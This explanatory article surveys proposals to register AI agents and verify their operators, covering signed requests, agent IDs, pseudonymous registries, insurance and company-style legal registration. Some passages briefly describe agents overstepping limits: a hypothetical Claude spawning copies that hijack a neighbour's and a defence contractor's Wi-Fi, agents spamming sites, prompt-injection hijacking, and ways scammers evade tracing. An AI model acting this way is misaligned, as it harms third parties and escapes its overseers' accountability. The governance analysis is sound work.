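# Agent registries and know-your-agent checks: proposals to register AI agents and verify who operates them

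## What it means to register an AI agent and to check one

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying, filing or messaging, with little human direction at each step. An agent registry is a maintained list that links agents, or the companies that provide them, to responsible persons and other recorded facts. In a know-your-agent check, a website, bank or public body works out which agent is contacting it, who operates the agent and what the person behind it has allowed. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed both. Most of the proposals are less than two years old, and as of December 2026 many are still papers, bills, draft standards or early products.

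### What an airline can tell about an agent

Suppose a traveller tells ChatGPT to book her a morning flight from Chicago to Denver next Friday, for no more than $300. The agent opens a browser on OpenAI's servers, goes to the airline's site, picks a flight and fills in the form.

To the airline, this looks almost like any other visit. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, had the agent open a test page and logged the request it sent. Nearly all of it matched what an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac would send, except for three lines: a digital signature, a line listing which parts of the request the signature covered and when it would expire (an hour after signing), and a line giving ChatGPT's web domain as the signer. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, current in late November 2026, describes the same three lines.

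OpenAI makes the signature with a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address on ChatGPT's domain. The airline, or the security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and runs a calculation that succeeds only if the private key made the signature and the signed parts of the message haven't changed since. This convention is called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026) are writing it up in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Their September 2026 text is a working draft that expires on 5 March 2027.

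A valid signature shows only that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The draft also does not require a signature to cover the body of a request, where a passenger's name and chosen fare would normally be sent.

The airline can therefore find out who runs the software if it trusts the domain or looks the agent up. Cloudflare, a large web-security company, lists OpenAI as the operator on its page *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* and marks the agent as one that end users can control. The signature does not identify the end user. The airline will have a passenger's name and a card, but the instruction could have come from the passenger's assistant or from a thief with the card. A login to a frequent-flyer account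 helps only a little. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, advises them to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

The airline doesn't know what the traveller authorised, because her instructions ("morning" and "$300") stay in her conversation with ChatGPT. If the agent books the 9 p.m. flight at $480, the airline receives a request that is just as valid as the right one would have been.

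These checks depend on the agent signing its requests, but many agents run inside the user's own browser instead. For Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales*, a journalist had Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, book a Southwest Airlines flight. Loosemore warns that a service may receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals from this kind of agent as from the person. Similarly, Faulkner reports in the trade publication Digital Transactions that client banks cannot reliably tell a customer from an agent acting for that customer.

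Proof of what the traveller allowed exists in prototype. On 12 November 2026 the travel-technology company Travelport, the agent company Booked AI, the payments company Basis Theory and Mastercard announced a live booking in which the user approved a specific itinerary and price before payment. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports that a Mastercard system tied this approval to the transaction, so the payment would have stopped if the two had not matched. Any later purchase needed fresh approval, and the agent never received the card number. The booking was a demonstration, and the companies did not give the airline, the fare or a launch date.

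Some airlines would rather not deal with AI agents at all. One day earlier, United Airlines had said that it would block them from booking tickets for travellers. *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) reports that the airline cited data privacy and regulatory compliance, and *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (CBS News, 2026) adds security risks and a possible breach of federal rules. A ban like this is easiest to enforce against agents that identify themselves, and an agent that works through the traveller's own browser may well get through.

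### The parties and the terms

The traveller is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. OpenAI is the *operator*, because it runs the agent and can stop it, and also the *provider*, because it builds the agent and offers it to others. These roles can easily be divided differently. If the traveller installs a free agent on her own laptop, she is both principal and operator, and the provider is whoever wrote the software, who may never know about her. The airline is the *relying service*, which has to decide whether to deal with the agent.

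The term "agent" is ambiguous. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent built on it and the process running at a given moment, and point out that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. Each running copy is an *agent instance*, and the one that books the Denver flight may exist for ten minutes.

An *agent identifier* is a code that distinguishes one agent, or one instance of an agent, from others and that somebody can link to information about it. In Web Bot Auth, the identifier is the address where the keys are hosted. All ChatGPT users' agents share the same address, so the airline cannot use it to tell this traveller's agent from another user's. Inside companies, agents often have no identifier of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that put the share of organisations treating agents as having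 their own identities at only 21.9%, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

A *credential* is a digitally signed statement about an agent that another party can verify, for instance that OpenAI operates it. *Delegation* is the principal's recorded grant of limited, revocable authority, such as permission that expires tonight to buy one ticket from Chicago to Denver, before noon, for up to $300. Agents also pass work to other agents, and Otsuka and colleagues hold that each handoff must narrow the authority. If the booking agent hands seat selection to a second agent, the second agent should not be able to buy a ticket. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that would let an outsider verify a chain of several handoffs.

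### Identifying, registering, licensing, authenticating

People often use these four words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about agent registries.

Identifying an agent means giving it a name or code that lets others tell it apart and recognise it again. No authority needs to be involved. OpenAI did it by publishing keys. The identity need not last, because an agent can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed their protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their software.

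Registering an AI agent means entering it on a list that somebody maintains. Similarly, a tail number identifies an aircraft, and the national register links that number to an owner, but neither shows that the aircraft is fit to fly. An authority judges that against a standard before granting an airworthiness certificate, which works as a licence. If a government forbids unregistered agents to operate, registration starts to resemble a licence too, but it still doesn't show that an agent is safe, because the registrar hasn't tested it.

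Authentication establishes whether a single request came from the party it names, so the airline has to repeat the check for every request. A forged request in OpenAI's name would still fail even if OpenAI appeared in every register. But a fraudster who uses his own domain and key passes every time, because his requests do come from him.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 research paper, distinguishes "identity binding", which ties an agent or its actions to a legal identity such as a person or company, from "certification", which covers claims about the agent, such as the tools it can access and how much autonomy it has. A register might record either or both. The claims are much harder to keep accurate than the link to a legal identity, because an operator can change an agent's tools within hours.

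### Where "know your agent" comes from

The phrase "know your agent" copies "know your customer", the identity check that banks and similar firms must make on the people and companies they serve. A World Economic Forum (2026) article by the chief executive of the identity company Socure traces that framework to the 1970s and 1980s, when money began to cross borders faster than trust and accountability could follow. Its main purpose is to prevent money laundering. In practice, a new customer uploads a photograph of an identity document and takes a selfie for comparison. The bank also checks whether the customer is eligible for the service and whether their behaviour looks criminal. The consultancy KPMG notes that expectations under the US Bank Secrecy Act, including customer identification and sanctions compliance, remain unchanged for agents.

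The phrase "know your agent" predates AI agents. The *MTS Training Course Manual* (2017), a Vienna text for money-transfer companies, uses it for vetting human and corporate agents, such as the post offices, drugstores and market traders that hand out cash under a transfer company's brand. Transfer companies examined agents' owners and track records before signing them up and monitored them afterwards. Some kept a database of all current and former agents and rejected applicants.

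The writers who applied the phrase to software seem to have taken it from the customer check, not from this earlier use. Birch and Hoffart (2025), in *Know your agent*, compared it with know-your-customer, know-your-business and know-your-employee, and argued that it is much more complicated than any of them. An undated blog post, *Agents Might be Helpful But How Do we Trust Them*, describes it as the agent version of the customer check that banks run. By October 2026, the phrase had appeared in a newspaper opinion piece, The Straits Times' *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026).

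Know-your-agent checks resemble a bank's know-your-customer checks less than the name suggests. A bank must by law check a customer's identity before opening an account, and it can turn away anyone who brings no document. An airline has to judge each request separately, usually has no such legal duty, and may not notice that a request comes from an agent. Companies that sell know-your-agent checks tend not to mention these differences. Experian's *What is Know Your Agent (KYA)?* promises that every action by an agent can be traced to a verified person, but this can be true only of agents that take part. Loosemore defines the term more cautiously, as checking and recording any evidence an agent brings, and also limiting consequential actions whether or not it brings any. The limits include spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

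### What registration is supposed to achieve

Advocates claim several benefits, and a scheme that serves one of them may do little for another.

One reason to register agents is to trace harm to somebody who can answer for it. Software has no legal personhood and cannot pay damages. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that once agents can start payments, a market needs a way to establish who authorised an action and under what mandate, and to reconstruct the action afterwards. Incidents involving agents in 2026 made this the most urgent argument for registration.

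Another purpose of a register is to keep out fraud and impersonation. Signatures already stop a stranger from passing as ChatGPT, but not from appearing under a new name. A register could prevent that if it tied each name to a verified person or company and refused those it had already expelled.

Registration might also help regulators see which agents are in use. But *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a 2025 publication from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, notes that agents may multiply so fast that listing them all in one global inventory would hardly be workable.

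The last benefit is access for honest agents. Bain & Company's *Is the Airline Industry Ready for Agent-Led Bookings?* describes an undated test in which consultants tried to use AI agents to book with several major airlines and two large online travel agencies. No tool reliably reached even the payment page, which the consultants counted as success. Some agents looped for 10 to 20 minutes on things like date pickers, a problem that should fade as models improve. But two-factor logins, identity challenges and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to screen out bots) also broke the bookings. Sites use these barriers deliberately, so an agent can legitimately get past them only if the site has a reason to let it through.

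Granting an agent access and tracing its actions require different information. An airline needs to recognise the operator to let ChatGPT's agent in, while tracing a fraudulent booking requires a way to reach the principal. A scheme that gives the principal's name to every site the agent visits would expose far more about them than ordinary browsing does. After the IETF's San Francisco meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents, and what follows for the people they act for. A scheme designed without a clear reason for identifying agents will probably collect the wrong facts.

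### Questions to put to each scheme

The schemes differ enough that it helps to ask the same things of each.

- What is the unit of registration? It could be the instance, the product, the provider or the principal. An entry for each instance would be precise, but there may be thousands at once and each may last minutes. One entry for ChatGPT's agent is manageable, and lumps together everyone who uses it. Registering providers misses whoever runs free software at home, and registering principals amounts to a register of people.
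- Who keeps the register? At present private companies keep the nearest thing, each in its own way. According to OpenAI, a site owner looking for its agent will find it as "ChatGPT Agent" at the security company Akamai, while Cloudflare's settings use "dots, OpenAI" in one place and "ChatGPT Operator" in another.
- Is it compulsory, and for whom? Web Bot Auth is voluntary. A legal duty reaches further on paper, but it still has to find the agents that do not declare themselves.
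- Who can read it? A public entry lets the airline check for itself. A closed one protects principals and commercial secrets, and leaves the airline dependent on whoever may look.
- What follows from absence or removal? An unlisted agent might face a fine, a blocked request, an extra confirmation step or nothing at all. Removal has force only if the agent cannot come back the next day under another name, which is why the money-transfer companies kept their rejected applicants on file.

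## AI governance researchers' proposals for agent identifiers

Most early thinking on identifiers for AI agents comes from three research proposals that Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote with several groups of co-authors in 2024 and 2025. Their scheme would give each agent instance an identifier. Chan and his co-authors asked for experiments and further study, and did not call for immediate legislation.

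In *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues argued that societies would need to know where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assessed three measures: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The company running an agent can monitor it and keep logs privately, but an identifier is visible to outsiders who deal with the agent. Identifiers could extend the idea of a watermark, which can mark a picture or text as machine-made, to actions such as purchases. The identifier could perhaps be one extra line in the request to a website.

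The identifier could link to an "agent card", which might give test results and past incidents for the underlying system, the agent's goal and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. The paper left open whether an identifier should single out one agent or only show that some agent was involved.

### What an ID attaches to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, defining an instance as a user together with a history of interaction. For a chatbot, that is roughly one chat session. The paper focuses on instances because two sessions of the same product can behave quite differently. One user may have given harmful instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked a session by hiding commands in a web page that the agent read (a "prompt injection"). General information about the product would not help someone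 dealing with the hijacked session.

An ID in this scheme contains an identifier and some attributes. The identifier consists of a code that all instances of a system share and a code unique to the instance. The attributes can be anything useful to whoever interacts with the instance, and the ID can include them or link to them. For a company trying out the scheme, Chan and colleagues suggested a link to the system's documentation, a link to a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

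Those family links matter because software can be copied in ways an aircraft with a tail number can't. Opening a new chat would create a new ID, while reopening a saved chat would keep the old one, since that chat's past incidents are still relevant. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch would get its own ID, linked to their common ancestor. A user could break these links just by pasting an old conversation into a new session. Detecting this would require comparing what users type across sessions, which the paper describes as invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high.

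### How a service obtains and checks an ID

The operator's system would send the ID with each request the agent makes, so a website or bank would receive it without asking. Auditors and regulators could get it later from the service's records. The operator could also show different parts of the ID to different readers, for example by disclosing the user's identity only to public authorities.

Before relying on an ID, a service needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the stated author issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature lets the service verify the author. Preventing someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent is harder. Chan and colleagues pointed to C2PA, a technical standard that ties statements about origin to a specific piece of content, as a model for tying an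 ID to each of an agent's outputs. They set aside the question of whether the information in the ID is true. An operator can validly sign an outdated document, and they noted that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

### A scam-call investigation, step by step

One of the examples in *IDs for AI Systems* follows a fraud from the first call to the culprit.

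1. A user starts an agent and tells it to carry out scam phone calls.
2. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different AI companies, and gives each of them calls to make.
3. Each sub-agent asks a telephone service for a line and presents its ID, which names the company running it and links to the ID of the original agent.
4. The telephone service connects the call and stores the ID in its call record.
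5. Some of the victims complain to the telephone service, which notifies the police.
6. The police look up the call records, find the IDs and contact the companies that ran the sub-agents. They may need a warrant to see those companies' logs.
7. The police and the companies follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and from there to the user.

Chan and colleagues acknowledged that, on a conservative reading, the IDs would only save time, because police could already ask internet providers to trace the internet addresses if the telephone service had recorded them. The scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing an AI company that doesn't issue them or by running the agents himself. As a remedy, Chan and colleagues proposed that the telephone service refuse a line to any agent without an ID.

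An agent's ID leads to an account with an AI company, but if a scammer opened the account under a false name, the ID may not reveal who they are. To address this, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes identity binding, which starts with authenticating the person or company behind the agent. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The paper leaves as research questions who may ask for the name, on what grounds, and whether there should be a registry of certain agent IDs at all.

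IDs would probably add more when an agent malfunctions. In another of the 2024 examples, an agent that collects recommendations for its user starts spamming forums and overloading websites. Each site can block it, but it moves on to others. Because every site has received the same ID, an operator who reads the sites' complaints can trace them all to one agent, shut it down and tell the user. Revoking the agent's access key at a single site would not stop it elsewhere or alert the user.

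### Why anyone would present an ID

A user gains little directly from showing an ID, so the papers suggest ways other parties could encourage it. Governments could require banks to obtain IDs for large transactions by agents. Websites could give agents that show an ID a faster and more reliable interface, let them skip CAPTCHAs, and slow down agents that don't. Large companies could prefer to deal with identified agents. The papers' precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which became normal without central enforcement after browsers began warning people about sites that lacked it.

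*Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts that digital platforms will matter most. People who hire through a freelance marketplace may want to know that a person is responsible for the work, even if an agent does it. Platforms also lose money to false identities. The paper cites the case of a man who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and creating fake accounts to play it.

Voluntary identification was still limited at the end of 2025. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, and only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests.

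One reason may be that agents that identify themselves honestly, but without proof, are more likely to be blocked. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites, changing only the name the software declared. When it called itself ChatGPT's page reader, 21% of the sites refused it although they served an ordinary browser, compared with 0.5% when it called itself Firefox. The researchers then sent a genuine Anthropic page reader, from an address that Anthropic publishes, to a sample of pages. It received 77% of the pages that had refused their imitation of it.

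This supports the prediction that operators will identify themselves to gain access, provided they can prove who they are. But the proof in this experiment was an address belonging to a large AI company, which someone running an agent at home does not have. The experiment also covered only reading pages, and a site that lets an agent read may still stop it from buying.

### Limits the authors concede

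People who run their own agents are the largest gap. If important services required IDs, these users would need an easy way to get one, or they would have to move to a big provider. Chan and colleagues suggested copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free HTTPS certificates automatically, but left the details to others. Issuing IDs automatically to anyone would keep the system open to hobbyists, but it would also let fraudsters get them.

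People can also steal or lend IDs. A stolen ID could lead investigators to an innocent user who lacks the money or expertise to show that the system failed. For this reason, the authors did not want an ID ever to be the only evidence in an investigation.

The information attached to an ID may also be misleading. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not carry out the checks it claimed. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. An agent registry that accepts whatever operators submit could be misleading in the same way.

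Chan and colleagues were concerned about privacy. A long-lived ID could let companies track an agent across sites, as cookies track a browser, and an agent that handles most of someone's affairs reveals a great deal about that person. Governments could force operators to reveal who is behind an ID. Services might rank users by their agents' records and unfairly exclude some. If most agents dealt only with agents that have IDs, people might have to accept these risks to take part in ordinary commerce. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended only limited experiments, in areas such as payments and contact with humans, and wanted agents without IDs to keep some access.

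A poor design could also be hard to replace. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* draws a comparison with the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks, which cannot verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. A version that can verify routes exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

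### A profile registered in advance

The 2024 papers proposed that the operator issue the ID but gave little detail on who would keep the records. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) assign the record-keeping to a third party in a proposal published in the online magazine AI Frontiers on 27 August 2026. They based it on a workshop held earlier that month with 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was also a senior author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. The immediate prompt for the proposal was an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Investigators traced those agents to OpenAI, but the next attacker might be harder to trace.

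Under the proposal, an independent registry records an agent's principal before the agent starts dealing with others. The registry issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which works like a licence plate. A stranger who sees it learns nothing about the principal but can ask the registry to trace it. The registry also holds an agent profile, which lists the agent's models and other components, its principal, what it may do and who authorised it, with further fields depending on the industry.

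A service can then ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that it has a valid identifier, or ask for particular parts of the profile. The airline in the Denver example might check only that somebody is answerable for the agent. A bank asked to move a large sum might request proof of authorisation or the principal's name.

A neutral party would hold the most sensitive data in escrow, and normally nobody could consult it. If the agent caused harm, the holder would release some or all of the data in response to due process of law. Hadfield and colleagues hold that none of this needs new legislation or a new government body, because companies could begin with existing and proposed technical standards.

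The design addresses several of the privacy objections to the 2024 scheme, but it could make a malfunctioning agent harder to detect. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user, so services can't combine their records. If agent identifiers worked this way, the forums and websites in the malfunction example could no longer tell that they were complaining about the same agent. Only the registry could make the connection, so it would have to handle incident reports as well as store names.

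The proposal also does not specify who would run the registries, how they would check that a principal is genuine, or what would happen to a careless registry. Escrow helps a victim only if a court can hold the identified person responsible. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without requiring users to register them in advance. Someone plants distinctive phrases or ideas, called canaries, in content that a suspicious agent will read. The company that provides the agent then searches its records for the canary to find the account behind it. In tests on real agents, detection was almost perfect when nobody tried to evade it. To counter evasion, the researchers used canaries that survive paraphrasing, so that filtering them out also made the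 agent worse at its task. But because the provider does the search, an agent running entirely on its owner's hardware would presumably avoid detection. The method also works only if somebody has noticed the agent and can still feed it text.

### Whether the state should require it

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an undated analysis for GovAI, Chan argues that private companies have strong reasons to build most agent infrastructure. Customers prefer agents they can control, so developers will build spending limits, undo functions and revocable permissions. Websites want to block spam and admit paying customers, so they will support ways to tell spam agents from customers' agents. Agents are also worth more to users if other companies' systems accept them. The early results on access fit this argument well.

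Chan finds only one task that clearly requires government. If a business wants its agent to present an official ID, the state has to give others a means of verifying it, for instance by publishing a cryptographic key. In other areas he thinks governments should watch for trouble and hold back from significant intervention for now:

- **Systemic risk.** Many firms may rely on the same agent and fail together, and customers rarely choose a product for its effect on the wider economy. The US introduced standard trading halts only after the 1987 stock market crash.
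- **Security and users' interests.** Companies may underinvest in protections that bring no quick return, or set default spending limits too high.
- **Neutrality.** A company that controls access may favour its own agents or its partners'.
- **Interoperability.** Rival identification systems may refuse to recognise each other's agents in order to keep customers.

If monitoring found failures, governments could regulate, set up their own institutions, or bring companies together to agree on standards. Chan also warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems and that people may avoid using the systems for fear of surveillance.

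But his reasoning about systemic risk also supports a public mandate for traceable agents. A pensioner defrauded by an agent benefits from an ID that leads to its principal, but she had no say in which agent the principal chose. Honest buyers gain little from being traceable by strangers, and fraudsters will try hard to avoid it. Voluntary identification would therefore mostly cover people whom the victim could have found anyway. *Visibility into AI Agents* concedes that voluntary standards might not reveal malicious use.

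Private identification may also depend on public registration. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that even market institutions such as credit rating agencies could not work without legally defined identities. An agency can rate a company because everyone agrees which company it is. Agents have no comparable identity, and a private registry would have trouble creating one alone, since an operator it expelled could sign up with a competitor.

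These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the state can require identification without building the system that provides it. The market will probably supply enough identification for agents to gain access to websites. It is much less likely to supply the kind that lets a stranger find an agent's principal after a fraud, so the case for a mandate looks stronger there, at least for services whose misuse hurts third parties, such as banks and telephone companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that frameworks in several jurisdictions increasingly treat agent identity as a basic requirement.

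A company required to demand IDs from agents, such as a telephone company, also has to catch agents that pose as people, and the surest way may be to make every customer prove that they are human. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests a milder alternative to a mandate, in which courts and regulators could consider compliance with identification standards when deciding the liability of people who run their own agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly proposes legal protections as a reward for registering, an approach that legal scholars have developed by analogy with company law.

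## Legal scholars' proposals to register agents as companies are registered

Registering a company changes people's legal position, unlike giving an AI agent an identifier. The company comes into existence when the registrar enters it in the register. It can then own property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name, and its owners are normally not liable for its debts. In 2026 several legal scholars proposed using registration in a similar way for AI agents. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues generally that law has to supply registration and identification systems for autonomous agents as well as rules about what they may do. Two academic articles from March 2026 contain more specific designs, one by Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania and the other by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib.

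### Werbach's three tiers

Werbach (2026) argues in *Agents, Inc* that ordinary tort, contract and agency law cannot deal with AI agents unless somebody can identify the responsible party, trace what caused the harm, establish who gave the agent its authority and, where the stakes are high, find money to pay the claim. He proposes a three-tier register.

Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that a court or regulator can refer to it and find its entry.

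Standard registration turns the agent into what Werbach calls a "legal-governance object", a new category of thing to which the law can attach rules. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the entry records the agent's function, the operator responsible for it, the data it may access and how autonomous it is. In return, the operator receives legal protections, and the main incentive is limited liability. A company's shareholders can normally lose only what they invested. For an agent, a victim could presumably claim only against whatever the operator had committed to the agent. If an operator abused the protection, a court could remove it and make the operator pay personally, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

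Full registration adds a surety bond and a Ricardian contract. With a surety bond, a third party, usually an insurer, promises to pay up to a fixed sum if a business fails to meet its obligations, then recovers the money from that business. Many US states require such bonds from building contractors. Werbach proposes that operators post the bond through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when set conditions are met. The Ricardian contract, which people can read as legal text and software can process as data, would set out how the parties resolve disputes.

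Suppose the operator of a purchasing agent posts a $50,000 bond, and the agent orders $8,000 of custom-made parts that its customer never authorised. The supplier brings a claim under the procedure in the contract. If the arbitrator agrees, the smart contract pays out $8,000, even if the operator has disappeared. A program can't judge whether an agent exceeded its authority, so the bond would be of little use without the dispute procedure. The bond would also cover only $50,000 of a $200,000 loss.

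### The insurance market

Werbach expects operators to register voluntarily, partly for the legal protections and partly because the register would make it possible to insure agents. A register would presumably help insurers price the risk by helping them count the agents of a given kind and compare their losses. Once insurers offered cover, businesses could insist on dealing with insured agents, which could lead more operators to register to get cover and so improve the data again. Werbach describes this as a self-sustaining cycle that needs no government mandate.

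Insurers currently lack information. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that they already carry agent risk under existing policies, mostly without having priced it, and that a growing number of policies exclude it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes start-ups and a few specialist insurers starting to cover the risks that these policies exclude. Trout now works at one such company.

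But an insurer could not learn from a standard registration how often an agent makes mistakes. According to GovAI, agents' capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, so insuring them is becoming harder. An insurer would also need test results and claims histories, and a claims history is of little use once the operator has replaced the underlying model. Thousands of agents built on one model could also fail on the same day. A register could show how many agents depend on that model, but no insurer could spread the loss by insuring more of them.

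CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* therefore recommends that governments license independent organisations to assess AI systems, and that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated losses too large for private insurers. The model for the backstop is the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that limits nuclear operators' liability and spreads large losses across the industry. If CSIS is right, Werbach's cycle would need substantial government help to start.

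### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an invented case set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT-7 service and sends out cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby routers, which in turn use a mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the user because the home network has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running an AI in the chain that approved a route and called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)".

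A court has to know which AI acted before it can decide who pays. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs. "Thin" identity ties an action to a person or company who may be liable. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalise the agent that caused the harm.

Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because people often can't foresee or monitor what their agents do. If a Walmart employee murdered several people, the law would punish the employee, who was best placed to prevent it. They think penalties can work on AIs too, conscious or not, because a system that pursues goals will tend to avoid conduct that would take away its means of reaching them. But the penalty has to fall on the AI responsible. If courts always punished Anna for what her identical twin Betty did, and Betty didn't care about Anna, the punishment would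 give Betty no reason to stop.

Some legal scholars propose an "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. If seventeen instances of Claude ran an A-corp, nobody would have to decide whether they were one agent or seventeen, because the law would deal only with the company. Anything done under the company's credentials would count as the company's own act, and the company couldn't defend itself by arguing that one of its agents had exceeded that agent's authority.

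Arbel and colleagues predict that thick identity would then emerge on its own. The AI that holds the company's master key needs the company's money and computing power to pursue its goals, so they expect it to give other AIs only narrow permissions until it trusts them. Companies whose agents pursued conflicting goals would run out of money and disappear. This is a theory about how AIs would behave inside a legal form with no track record. It also assumes that the company owns enough to be worth protecting.

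### Checking a signed request against the registry

A national registry would record each A-corp's existence, ownership and public keys. The state, or a body it designates, would vouch for the keys, whereas with Web Bot Auth an operator publishes its key on its own web domain. For the flight from Chicago to Denver, the check would go roughly as follows.

1. The traveller sets up an A-corp. The registry records her as the owner and lists the company's number and public key. The AI that manages the company holds the matching private key.
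2. The managing AI gives a booking agent a token, which is a signed permission to buy one ticket to Denver for up to $300 before midnight.
3. The booking agent sends the airline its request, together with the company's number, the token and a signature.
4. The airline looks up the number in the registry and uses the public key listed there to check the signature. Arbel and colleagues expect this to take 100 to 300 milliseconds.
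5. The airline compares the request with the permission. A $480 fare fails, much as a card payment fails when it exceeds the cardholder's limit.
6. If everything matches, the airline sells the ticket to the A-corp and keeps the signed request as evidence of which token authorised the purchase.

The token would show the airline her $300 limit, but only if the managing AI had interpreted her instructions correctly. If that AI wrote $500 into the token by mistake, the $480 ticket would pass every check.

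The registry could also publish an agent's permissions, for example that it may commit its company to at most $10,000 and only until a certain date. Today, someone dealing with a company's employee may have to guess what the board has authorised.

Arbel and colleagues are less clear about who can see who owns an A-corp. They want A-corps to disclose their owners, and changes of ownership to take effect only when publicly recorded. But they also compare the credential to a credit card, where the merchant sees that the card is valid and the bank reveals the holder only under legal process. If the ownership record is public, anyone with the company's number can look up its owner.

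A more serious limitation is that signatures leave a trail only where someone requires them. An agent that logs in to a neighbour's router with a default password has no reason to present a token, and the router doesn't require one. In the Wi-Fi case, investigators would have to find a signed transaction elsewhere in the chain of events, such as a payment to MeshBoost, and work back from that.

### Authority written down by a responsible person

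*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, focuses more on the documents behind a registration. It describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which each agent is a registered "legal object" tied to an identified person or company. That person or company also executes "smart legal instruments", which set out the agent's authority both in legal language and in rules that software can apply. Before the agent acts, software on each party's side checks the action against these instruments and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. AULA is meant to stop an agent before it departs from its registered function, whereas Werbach's bond and dispute procedure apply afterwards.

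The designs also differ in their technology. Werbach wants a decentralised registry on a blockchain. AULA would allow a conventional register if its keeper is independent of every AI operator. Its public entries would not show names. Arbel and colleagues reject blockchains because the designers of blockchains meant them to work anonymously and without government, and A-corps are supposed to do the opposite.

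Natasha Blycha and her co-authors, who devised AULA, argue that an operator who has signed a precise statement of an agent's authority can't later claim that nobody had considered its limits. They concede that this helps mainly in disputes between parties who have dealt with each other. A document that the operator drafted doesn't settle what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and they defer the question of how it affects claims by strangers. In November 2026 they were still running simulations to test whether AULA reduces harm.

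### Who would sign up

Arbel and colleagues also expect businesses to prefer registered agents, but unlike Werbach they don't think this would be enough. Like any voluntary scheme, the register would miss fraudsters and do little for strangers. Many honest businesses would also prefer not to ask who is behind an agent, because checks cost money and drive customers away. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require agents that take significant actions to act through A-corps and require businesses to check them, perhaps starting with finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

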